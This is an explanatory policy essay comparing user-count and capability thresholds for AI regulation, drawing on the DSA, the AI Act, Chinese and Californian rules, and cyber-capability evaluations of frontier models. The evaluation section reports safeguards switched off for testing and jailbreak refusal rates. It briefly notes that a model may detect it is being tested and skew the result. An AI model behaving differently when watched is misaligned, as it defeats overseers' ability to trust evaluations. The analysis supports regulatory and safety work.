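# Adoption Share versus Capability Level as Triggers for AI Regulation

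## What a regulatory trigger is and how the two kinds differ

A regulatory trigger is a rule that imposes duties when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Such triggers are common in law, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Much of the debate about triggers for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns two kinds. An adoption trigger measures how widely people use a product, as a share of a market or population or as a number of users or units. A capability trigger measures what a system can do, either by testing it or by estimating its abilities from something easier to measure.

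Two hypothetical systems show how the triggers differ. The first is a weak chatbot that could not help anyone break into a computer network but has 50 million monthly users in the European Union. The second is a powerful model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws but is used only by 200 engineers at the company that built it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has an adoption trigger, placing its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users. A similar rule for AI systems would cover the chatbot but not the powerful model, even if the model grew to 20 million users. A capability trigger, such as a hacking test with a pass mark, would cover the powerful model while it still had 200 users, but would never cover the chatbot, however popular it became.

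There are reasons for using either kind of trigger. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) warn that a widely used chatbot may lean politically, repeat gender stereotypes or mislead people about climate change. Each exchange has a trivial effect, but the effects add up across millions of users, even if the model is far from the technological frontier. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, though at lower severity, since "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". Harm from very capable models could be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely it is.

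### The parts of a trigger

A regulatory trigger has six parts: the quantity measured, the threshold, who does the measuring, who designates, how long firms have to comply, and how they leave the regime. Public debate tends to focus on the threshold. Designation is the official decision that a particular product or firm is subject to the heavier duties.

The EU AI Act's rule for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, illustrates most parts of a trigger. The quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the threshold is 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model "with systemic risk". The provider counts the operations and, under *Article 52*, must notify the European Commission within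 two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate models that nobody notified it about, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider whose model was designated in this way may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

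Under the DSA, platforms have four months to comply after designation, and they lose the designation only after a full year below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *DSA* overview.

Small choices about the other parts of a trigger can matter as much as the threshold. If firms count their own users and publish the figure twice a year, a product can exceed the threshold for months before any outsider knows. A rule can also set when a model stops being covered. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an early version of the California study in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest exempting a model that has fallen out of use or that has not contributed materially to the risk in question after months of deployment. Under such a rule, a model could be covered because of its capability and later exempted because few people use it.

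### Adoption and the figures that resemble it

Adoption share is a fraction, so it needs a denominator. A population is easier to use as the denominator than a market, because defining a market requires deciding which products belong in it. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more from its 2020 level, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Market share can also fall while the number of users grows. If a chatbot goes from serving 6 million of 10 million chatbot users to 20 million of 50 million two years later, its users more than triple but its share drops from 60% to 40%, so a trigger set at half the market would no longer cover it.

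For AI models, the relevant user count is reach, the number of people who directly interact with a given model in a set period. This includes people who type a prompt but not people who only read an article the model wrote. Röttger and colleagues point out that counting those readers would put practically every internet user within reach of every major model.

Revenue may not reflect how many people use a system. A free chatbot may earn very little from its 50 million users, while a specialist model that a dozen banks rent may earn a great deal. An advantage of using revenue is that firms already keep accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulation more commonly relies on thresholds of revenue, spending or computing power than on capability.

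Economy-wide uptake is the percentage of all people or firms that use AI of any kind. It is informative about labour markets, but no single provider crosses a threshold based on it, so it cannot identify which products should face heavier duties. Röttger and colleagues leave labour market disruption aside because the AI Act regulates specific models.

### Capability and its proxies

Capability is what a system can do, and nobody observes all of it. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified task, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, so it measures only part of the model's capability. *Recital 111*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after it reaches the market.

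Training compute is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for capability, which is not. The recital calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. It works because models trained with more computation can generally do more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, since risk also depends on how many malicious people use the model, how able they are and how well society has prepared. Compute is an even less direct proxy for risk. The paper proposes using it only as a first filter to find models worth a closer look, and using capability thresholds to decide when extra safety measures are necessary.

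The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold moves as the field advances. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its risks and uses have not changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also stresses that the abilities of current systems come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. The same model with better tools may pass a test that it failed a month earlier, with no change in its training compute.

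### Expected harm

A simple identity ties the two kinds of trigger together:

expected harm = number of uses × expected harm per use

Adoption tracks the number of uses, while capability mainly affects the harm per use. The table below uses invented numbers to compare the two systems from the start of the section over one month. The last column shows what would happen if the company released the engineers' model to the public.

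| | Weak chatbot | Engineers' model | Engineers' model after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 200 | 50 million |
| Uses per user | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total uses | 500 million | 200,000 | 500 million |
| Expected harm per use | €0.002 | €5 | €5 |
| Expected harm | €1 million | €1 million | €2.5 billion |

The chatbot's €0.002 might come from one exchange in 100,000 going wrong at an average cost of €200. The engineers' €5 might be a one-in-a-million chance of a €5 million accident. The total expected harm is the same, but an adoption trigger catches only the chatbot and a capability trigger catches only the engineers' model. Either trigger would catch the released version, but neither would reflect that its expected harm is 2,500 times larger than in the other two cases. Regulators who use an adoption trigger in effect assume that harm per use is similar across products,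 while those who use a capability trigger in effect assume that they can consider the number of uses later.

A more capable model may cause less harm per use in ordinary work, because it makes fewer mistakes, but more harm when someone with bad intentions uses it. Capability and adoption are also not independent, because better models attract more users. The number of users is an imperfect measure of use, since engineers who run software agents all day can generate more activity than a far larger group of casual users.

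Researchers have applied versions of the identity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate on a safety test by how common the behaviour is in real life and by how severe each harm is. For misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting thresholds directly in expected harm, estimated from both the model's capability and the conditions of its release. This would be the most principled kind of trigger, but Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

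The identity stops being useful when a single use can be catastrophic. Suppose the engineers' model runs 200,000 times without incident, and then one user's run causes €10 billion of damage. The average over all the runs is about €50,000 each, but the record before the accident showed zero, and counting uses more carefully would not have helped. Safety regulators in other fields have met the same difficulty. Koessler and colleagues report that, for deaths, regulators more often set limits on several pairs of likelihood and severity than on a single expected value. The identity can also mislead when each use does little harm, because the harm per use can depend on the number of uses. A political bias that reaches a hundred people changes no election, but the same bias across 50 million might.

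### Choosing what to measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI developers into four types.

| Type | Example for AI | Older rule of the same type | Purpose it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US injury logs, with a partial exemption for firms of 10 people or fewer | Sparing start-ups |
| Cost | Cost of the computation behind a model | US air-pollution permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons a year | Confining duties to expensive models |
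| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Discouraging misuse of dangerous abilities |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The DSA's 45 million users | Scrutinising harm from wide adoption |

An adoption trigger is an impact threshold, and a capability trigger that uses tests is a model threshold. A training compute trigger is a cost threshold because it measures the resources used to train a model, although compute is usually treated as a measure of capability and legislators have used it as a proxy for what a model can do.

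The study's main advice is to start from the purpose of the rule. Test results suit legislators worried about what a malicious user could do with one model, while the number of users suits those worried about disruption from mass use. Purpose alone does not settle the choice of trigger, so the study adds three practical tests.

Determination time is when someone can first know the quantity a trigger depends on. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but has evaluation results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. This timing limits the duties a trigger can impose, because a company that learns after release that it has crossed the threshold cannot go back and choose its training data more carefully.

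Measurability means that people agree on how to measure the quantity. Adoption is fairly measurable because companies that host a model mostly track their users already, whereas evaluators still dispute which tests of dangerous capability to trust. The exception is open-weight models, whose developers may not know how many people use them because anyone can download and run the parameters.

Capability triggers are easier for outsiders to verify than adoption triggers. Outsiders can rerun a capability test if they have access to the model, but user numbers sit on company servers, and Röttger and colleagues consider them very difficult, if not impossible, for third parties to reconstruct. The California study cites an earlier New York AI rule that left firms to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

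Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about every type of threshold. They call generic developer thresholds generally undesirable, since some leading AI companies have few staff and some huge companies do little AI work. They say compute should not be used alone, and that evaluation results and observed impact are "promising" but not ready. The warning about developer thresholds may be too strong. If the Carnegie Endowment is right that rules aimed at a model's characteristics go out of date quickly, a measure of the company, such as its spending on AI research, might stay useful longer than a headcount or a compute figure.

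Arnold and Bernardo wanted four more tests on the list: how closely the quantity tracks the risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clearly a firm can tell in advance whether the rule covers it, and how well the measure works as conditions change. The final version has only three tests. Leaving out circumvention is a gap, because a firm can easily keep some quantities just under the threshold even when they are easy to measure and verify.

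The choice between adoption and capability triggers depends mostly on which is harder for a firm to game, which has the shorter lag between crossing the threshold and the duties applying, and which better suits a technology that spreads as fast as AI. Chatbots can grow without shipping goods, but even the online marketplace Temu, which opened in the EU in April 2023, reported about 93.7 million monthly users there by October 2024, according to the European Commission.

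## How adoption triggers count users

Temu itself reported the 93.7 million users, using the DSA's definition, which includes people who scroll through a few listings and buy nothing. A user threshold means little until the law defines a user, and laws on AI and online services define users quite differently.

### Active recipients under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to online platforms and online search engines. Platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, store other people's content and show it to the public. Search engines let people search, in principle, the whole web. The DSA calls users "active recipients". On a platform, this means anyone who sees content there or asks the platform to host some. On a search engine, the person must submit a query and see results from its index, so someone who only opens the home page does not count.

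The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains how to apply these definitions. A marketplace must count shoppers who never log in, traders who list goods and firms that place advertisements. A shop that sells its own products beside other traders' products must count every visitor, since people who come for the shop's products also see the other traders' products on the same pages. Someone who sees a platform's content only indirectly, through another service's links or search results, does not count.

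Firms should count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop once "where possible", but the guidance does not allow them to track people to do so. A visitor who never logs in may therefore be counted twice. Firms that can recognise bots may subtract them but do not have to. As a result, two honest firms with the same audience could publish noticeably different figures.

The published number is the average of monthly user counts over the past six months. A service that grew steadily from 20 million users in the first month to 70 million in the sixth would report 45 million, just enough for designation. A service with 30 million users in five of the months and 90 million in the other would report 40 million and not be designated. Averaging filters out brief spikes but understates the current size of fast-growing services.

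The guidance is loosely worded where it says the figure should reflect everyone who used the service "at least once in the previous six month period", which sounds like a six-month total rather than a monthly average. If a different 10 million people used a service each month, the monthly average would be 10 million but the six-month total would be 60 million. The average fits the wording of the law better. The Commission can set a single counting method in secondary legislation, but it had not done so when it issued this guidance, which is not binding.

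### From the published figure to designation

Providers first had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. They post the numbers on their own websites and need not send them to anyone, though the Commission encourages them to. The German software company SAP's page *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA* lists 221,338, about 0.5% of the threshold. The Commission and national authorities can demand the number and an explanation of how the firm calculated it. The Commission can also rely on other data after giving the provider a chance to respond.

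A service that publishes a user count above 45 million takes on the heavier duties only after the Commission consults the member state where the provider is established and then adopts a decision, according to Article 33 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The European Commission reported that it designated 19 services in April 2023, three pornographic platforms that December, and another pornographic platform and two fast-growing marketplaces in April 2024. These 25 designations exceeded its original forecast, and by November 2025 it had withdrawn only one. With Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the total has since reached 28, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

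After designation, a provider has four months to prepare to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, undergo annual independent audits, set up a separate compliance function and give regulators data on request.

A service must spend a full year below the threshold before it can leave, so a platform whose half-yearly figures were 46, 44, 46 and 44 million would remain under the duties throughout. If a single figure below the threshold were enough to leave, the platform would gain or lose the duties every six months, leaving little time to complete an audit.

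The threshold also changes slowly. The Commission must revise it if the population changes by 5%, or about 22 million people, but the population has grown by only 2.7 million. The new threshold would be 10% of the population at that time, rounded to the nearest million, so 5% growth would raise it to about 47 million.

The Commission concluded in 2025 that 45 million users was still the right threshold, partly because the rule had covered many kinds of service and had quickly been applied to Temu and Shein, which did not yet operate as marketplaces in the EU when the law passed. This is good evidence that the procedure finds large services, but weak evidence that harm becomes systemic at 45 million users rather than 20 million, because it includes no comparison with services below the threshold.

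The rule also covers only platforms and search engines. The Commission accepts that an AI system can be either, but a chatbot that neither searches the web nor shows other users' content could have 100 million users and still not be covered.

### China's two thresholds for AI companions

China sets far lower thresholds for a much narrower class of product. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions and virtual partners. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research,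 unless the service involves such interaction.

Article 22 of the final text requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and report to the provincial internet regulator when its service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Both thresholds appear in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the final measures, and in a Chinese summary by the law firm Han Kun (2026). The December 2025 draft, which the news site Huanqiu published, had the same thresholds.

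User numbers are one of several triggers in the article. A provider must also carry out an assessment when it launches a service or adds human-like features, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when there are security risks that may affect national security or the public interest. The draft's version of this last trigger also mentioned the rights of individuals and organisations and a lack of safety measures. Regulators can order an assessment as well.

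Every service needs an assessment at launch, so the user thresholds mainly require a second one. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and time spent on the service, and how the provider handles users in crisis. Most of this information does not exist on launch day. A companion app with 5,000 test users can describe its plan for responding to someone who threatens self-harm, but only an app with 100,000 regular users can report how often the plan worked.

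A service needs to meet only one of the two thresholds. An app with 1.2 million accounts, of which 30,000 are still active, meets only the first, while an app with 200,000 accounts and 150,000 active users meets only the second. Registered users are easy to count because the measures already require providers to register their users. But the measures do not define an active user, set a deadline for the assessment after a service passes a threshold, or include a rule for services that later shrink.

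A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation is serious, faces a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. App stores are probably a more serious threat to providers, because they must check whether a service has completed its assessment and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

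### California's short-lived threshold

California's AI Transparency Act used a threshold of 1 million monthly users for less than two months. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), from 2 August 2026 firms above the threshold had to embed a hidden mark in each image, video or audio file their AI systems generated, offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting their systems' output. The act does not cover text. Each violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

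The original definition, in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, covered anyone who produced a generative AI system with "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" that was publicly accessible in California. The system had to be accessible in California, but its users could be anywhere. On a plain reading, the definition covered the maker of an image generator with 1.1 million users in Japan and 500 in California. Firms therefore did not have to find out where their users lived, but the threshold did not measure adoption in California.

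A new law, SB 1000, removed the threshold with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the act now covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in the state, apart from a few exemptions. A California State Assembly committee analysis had listed this change among "various minor adjustments", although it means that a firm with 30,000 users, which previously had no duties under the act, now has all of them.

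There is a good argument for the change. A hidden mark helps whoever later comes across the file, and a convincing fake video misleads people just as well whether the tool that made it has 20,000 users or 20 million. Under the old rule, someone who wanted to make unmarked fakes could choose a small tool. An adoption trigger is better suited to the websites that spread such files, and a 2025 amendment to the act used one for them. The amendment covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users in the prior 12 months, according to the National Law Review. Their duties start in January 2027.

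### Thresholds as shares of a population

The thresholds are easier to compare as shares of a population. The table also includes South Korea, whose AI Basic Act uses 1 million daily users as one test for whether a foreign firm must appoint a local representative.

| Rule | Threshold | Share of population | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, DSA | 45 million monthly users | About 10% | Risk assessments and yearly audits |
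| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 1 million daily users | About 2% | Local representative |
| California, until September 2026 | 1 million monthly users, anywhere | At most 2.6% of Californians | Marks on AI-generated media |
| China, registered users | 1 million accounts | About 0.07% | Security assessment |
| China, active users | 100,000 monthly users | About 0.007% | Security assessment |

As a share of population, the EU's threshold is about 1,400 times as high as China's lower one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a service with 1 million daily users has more than 1 million monthly users, and registered accounts include people who stopped using the service long ago. But different definitions of a user cannot explain a gap this large on their own.

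The thresholds differ partly because the rules address different kinds of harm. The DSA deals with harm to society, such as the spread of disinformation, and a service can hardly distort public debate across the EU if only a few thousand people see it. China's measures deal mostly with harm to individuals, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent, a service with 100,000 users would have 100 such cases. If China waited until a service reached 10% of its population, as the EU does, there would be 140,000 cases before the rule applied.

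Annual audits and supervision from Brussels are expensive for both firms and regulators, so it makes sense to reserve them for a few dozen services. A security assessment is a report that a provincial office can review, so regulators can require one from many more firms. South Korea's rule only requires a firm to have someone in the country whom regulators can contact.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

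The EU's AI Act also takes users into account, though they play a smaller part than training compute. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Two of the criteria it must consider, listed in Annex XIII, concern users.

The first criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The annex presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. This is a low bar, since 10,000 is about 0.03% of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. The second criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

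Passing 10,000 business users establishes only one of the factors that the Commission weighs when deciding whether to classify a model as having systemic risk, whereas passing the compute threshold creates a presumption that it should be classified that way. The number is also a crude measure, because a bakery with three employees and a bank with 30,000 each count as one business user, and a company that downloads an open-weight model without registering does not count at all.

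It is unclear whether reach alone could ever be sufficient. Recital 111 treats a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which suggests a popular but mediocre model could qualify. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, but they propose it as one criterion among others.

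### A proposal for counting the users of a model

Annex XIII does not explain how to count end users, but Röttger and colleagues propose a method in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would place the duty to report on whoever makes a model available, even if someone else developed it. A start-up that runs an open-weight model for its customers would have to report its users, and so would a company that offers a model only to its own staff. People who run a model on their own computers for private use would not have to report, because the researchers expect them to add little to counts in the millions.

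Each month, providers would report up to three numbers for every general-purpose model that they offer:

- For websites and apps with accounts, the number of registered users who sent the model more than N requests in a period T, such as a month.
- For websites and apps without accounts, the number of unique IP addresses that sent more than N requests.
- For application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model, the number of users who made more than N requests.

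The regulator would add these numbers across all providers of a model and compare the total with a threshold. The study does not set N, but it recommends a value above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. This is stricter than the DSA, which counts anyone who views a platform once.

Counting each API customer as one user would give far too low a total, because one customer may be an app with a million users. The proposal corrects for this by also requiring the app's operator to report. Suppose 3 million people use a model through its developer's chatbot and 2 million use it through a travel app. The developer also has 50,000 API customers, including the travel app. The count would be 3.05 million without the app's report and 5.05 million with it.

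That total is now too high. If 400,000 people use both the chatbot and the travel app, it counts them twice, and it also counts the app's API account as a person. Someone who uses both the API and the chatbot of one provider can also be counted twice. The true number in the example is about 4.65 million, so the count is about 9% too high. Röttger and colleagues consider the likely effect of double counting negligible but don't estimate it, and the overlap could be substantial for a model built into several popular products. Still, a 9% overcount is a much smaller error than missing a third of the users.

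Small providers would be exempt from reporting. The researchers suggest a cut-off in the thousands of users, counted across all the models a provider offers, and expect that hundreds of providers would still have to report. They chose users over staff or revenue because a tiny firm can serve many people. The exemption creates another undercount. If the cut-off were 5,000, 500 small apps with 4,000 users each could together give a model 2 million unreported users. The study assumes that a few large providers serve most users and suggests a cut-off that captures perhaps 90% of total use. That would limit the error overall, but not for a model popular mostly with small developers.

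Nobody knows how many users each model has, which makes it hard to choose the threshold for the model itself. The researchers suggest starting the reports several months before setting any threshold, and then setting it so that only the most popular models exceed it, probably at millions of users. The scheme depends on the AI Act allowing the Commission to require such reports, which the researchers do not address.

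### Why not surveys or downloads

Letting firms count their own users is an obvious weakness, so Röttger and colleagues considered two alternatives. One was public data, such as downloads from Hugging Face (a website that hosts AI models), stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, news coverage and search traffic. They rejected all of these measures. A company can download a model once and offer it to 2 million people, while an automated script can download it every hour without anyone using it. Public data also cannot show how many users are in the EU or when a model has fallen back below a threshold, and closed models have no download figures. Some measures, such as social media mentions, are easy to inflate.

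The other option is to ask people which models they use. The study's main objection is that few people know. The AI Act regulates specific models, and someone who uses ChatGPT usually cannot tell which version answered. A regulator would also need large, representative samples every month, which would be expensive.

The objection is convincing for models but weaker for products, whose names people know. In a random sample of 10,000 people, an estimate of a 10% share has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, or 2.6 million people in the EU. That is too imprecise to distinguish a platform with 44 million users from one with 46 million, but it could show that a platform reporting 20 million users has 45 million. The same survey would be useless at China's level, 0.007% of the population, because the sample would contain, on average, less than one user.

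### Risks that come from reach alone

Counting users makes sense only if wide use itself creates risk. Röttger and colleagues argue that it does, mainly because of bias, though they concede that this risk is probably less severe than the risk from frontier capabilities. Their examples also include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, and one that treats American customs as normal and so gradually makes cultures more alike. Such harm comes from ordinary use, whereas capability risks depend more on deliberate misuse, so the two need different methods of detection and prevention.

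The study describes a plausible way harm could arise but does not measure how far a biased chatbot shifts anyone's opinion. Counting each model's users separately can also miss widespread exposure. If five models share the same bias and each has 4 million users, up to 20 million people are exposed to it, but a threshold of 5 million users per model would cover none of the models.

The researchers also see a mismatch between the risk and the duties that classification brings. They examined the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet the Act's requirements. All four types of risk it singled out came from frontier capabilities, and it listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as additional risks to consider. Some of its duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, would do nothing about political bias, but a provider could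 add tests for bias to the risk report it already has to write.

Extending the rules to popular but less capable models would also have drawbacks. More firms would have to comply, regulators would need expertise in social effects as well as technical safety, and bias is politically contentious. Röttger and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

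## How capability triggers measure AI models

Unlike a trigger based on user numbers, a capability trigger requires knowing what a model can do. AI companies and a few government institutes test models directly. Most AI laws instead use the number of computing operations that went into training a model as a proxy for its abilities. Tests are a better measure of danger, but they are slow to design and quickly become outdated. The operation count is a much weaker guide to danger, but a developer knows it before the model exists.

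### From a feared harm to a decision

Direct measurement takes six steps. An evaluator names a feared harm, identifies the ability that would enable it, builds tests for that ability, gets the model to perform as well as it can, compares the result with a threshold and decides what to do. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses this process to judge whether its models have become dangerously good at hacking. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results directly relevant to that judgement.

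OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for models capable of cyberattacks on well-protected systems, such as those that run a power grid. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches this level if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

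Neither description contains a number. If a model breaks into three of ten hardened systems, evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether three is "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened".

Evaluators used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a contestant breaks into a small prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute began building its own practice networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI started from the attacks it was concerned about and built ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

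One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so a model can solve it only by finding an unintended weakness.

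Getting a model to perform at its best in a test is difficult. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards because a model that refuses to hack scores zero regardless of its ability, and a criminal may find a way around the refusals. Too small a budget can also lower a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so an evaluator who stopped every run at $50 might have recorded repeated failures.

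The number of attempts also matters, because ten failures in a row are poor evidence that a model is safe. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker with that success rate would almost certainly get in at least once in 20 attempts, which would cost about $3,400 at $168 each.

The results on Zero Energy were much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and in about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), which implies a true success rate of at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra also solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But nobody was defending the network during the test, whereas staff at a real company might notice an intruder and cut off the connection. A set-up error also gave the models extra starting access. AISI still considers the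 result to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy is a simulated network, so it is mainly relevant to OpenAI's description of a complete attack. The evidence on flaws in real systems is less decisive. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
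|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* calls this a sharp increase, and scores on a separate test of complete attacks also rose from 27% to 59%. Yet the model that solved AISI's hardest range every time it finished a run failed every Elite challenge here. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A law with a 35% threshold would cover GPT-6 Astra if it used the Hard challenges but not if it used the Medium ones.

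Before the release of Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Acting before danger is proven reverses the burden of proof. A rule that applies until the developer can rule out the danger covers every model with ambiguous test results, which a rule requiring proof of danger would exempt, but it also covers some harmless models.

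The next step is to assess safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 12 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. Refusals alone are not enough, and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors them across longer stretches of conversation.

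### A threshold met by forecast

OpenAI had test results for the model it was judging, but in November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met one of its own thresholds because of what it expected to happen. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more capable faster than anyone can make them safe. It applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

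The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were progressing on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

A trigger that counts expected progress can take effect before a dangerous model exists, when a company can still change how it trains the model or strengthen its security. But outsiders cannot rerun a company's forecast the way they can rerun a test. Two companies with identical models and data could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one has more cautious forecasters. Anthropic volunteered that it had met its threshold, but a law that imposed expensive duties could not rely on companies to do so, since a company could delay the duties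 simply by forecasting slower progress.

Forecasts work better as legal triggers when the company controls the quantity being forecast. The EU's AI Act already uses a forecast by requiring providers to report a model that will pass its compute threshold. This is reasonable because the provider has booked the chips and planned the training run. Companies don't plan research speed-ups in the same way, so forecasts of them are less suitable as triggers.

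A law could leave less room for judgement by fixing the forecasting method. For example, it might apply the duties if the change in a company's measured speed-up over the past six months, continued for another year, would bring the company to the threshold. If the threshold is a threefold speed-up and a company has gone from 1.5 to 2 in six months, gaining another 0.5 every six months would take it to 3 within a year, so the duties would apply now. The company and the regulator could still dispute the measurements, but not the rate of progress to assume.

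### Capability tests in law

Company frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California has made them enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

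The law thus lets each company choose its own threshold and punishes it for ignoring that threshold. The advantage is that engineers who know the models write the tests and can revise them quickly. The drawback is that a company that promises less has less to violate, so companies have a reason to write their thresholds in vague words like "many" and "hardened".

Legislators could avoid this by writing a specific test into law, but few tests last long enough. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Models went from first solving the weakly defended network to solving the hardest one in eight months, and many laws take longer than that to pass. Once every leading model passes a test, regulators can no longer use it to decide which model needs most attention.

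A law stays useful longer if it names the ability and lets an agency choose the tests. The AI Act does this in Article 51, which allows the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Even a well-chosen test can give an unreliable result, for instance if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Counting operations instead

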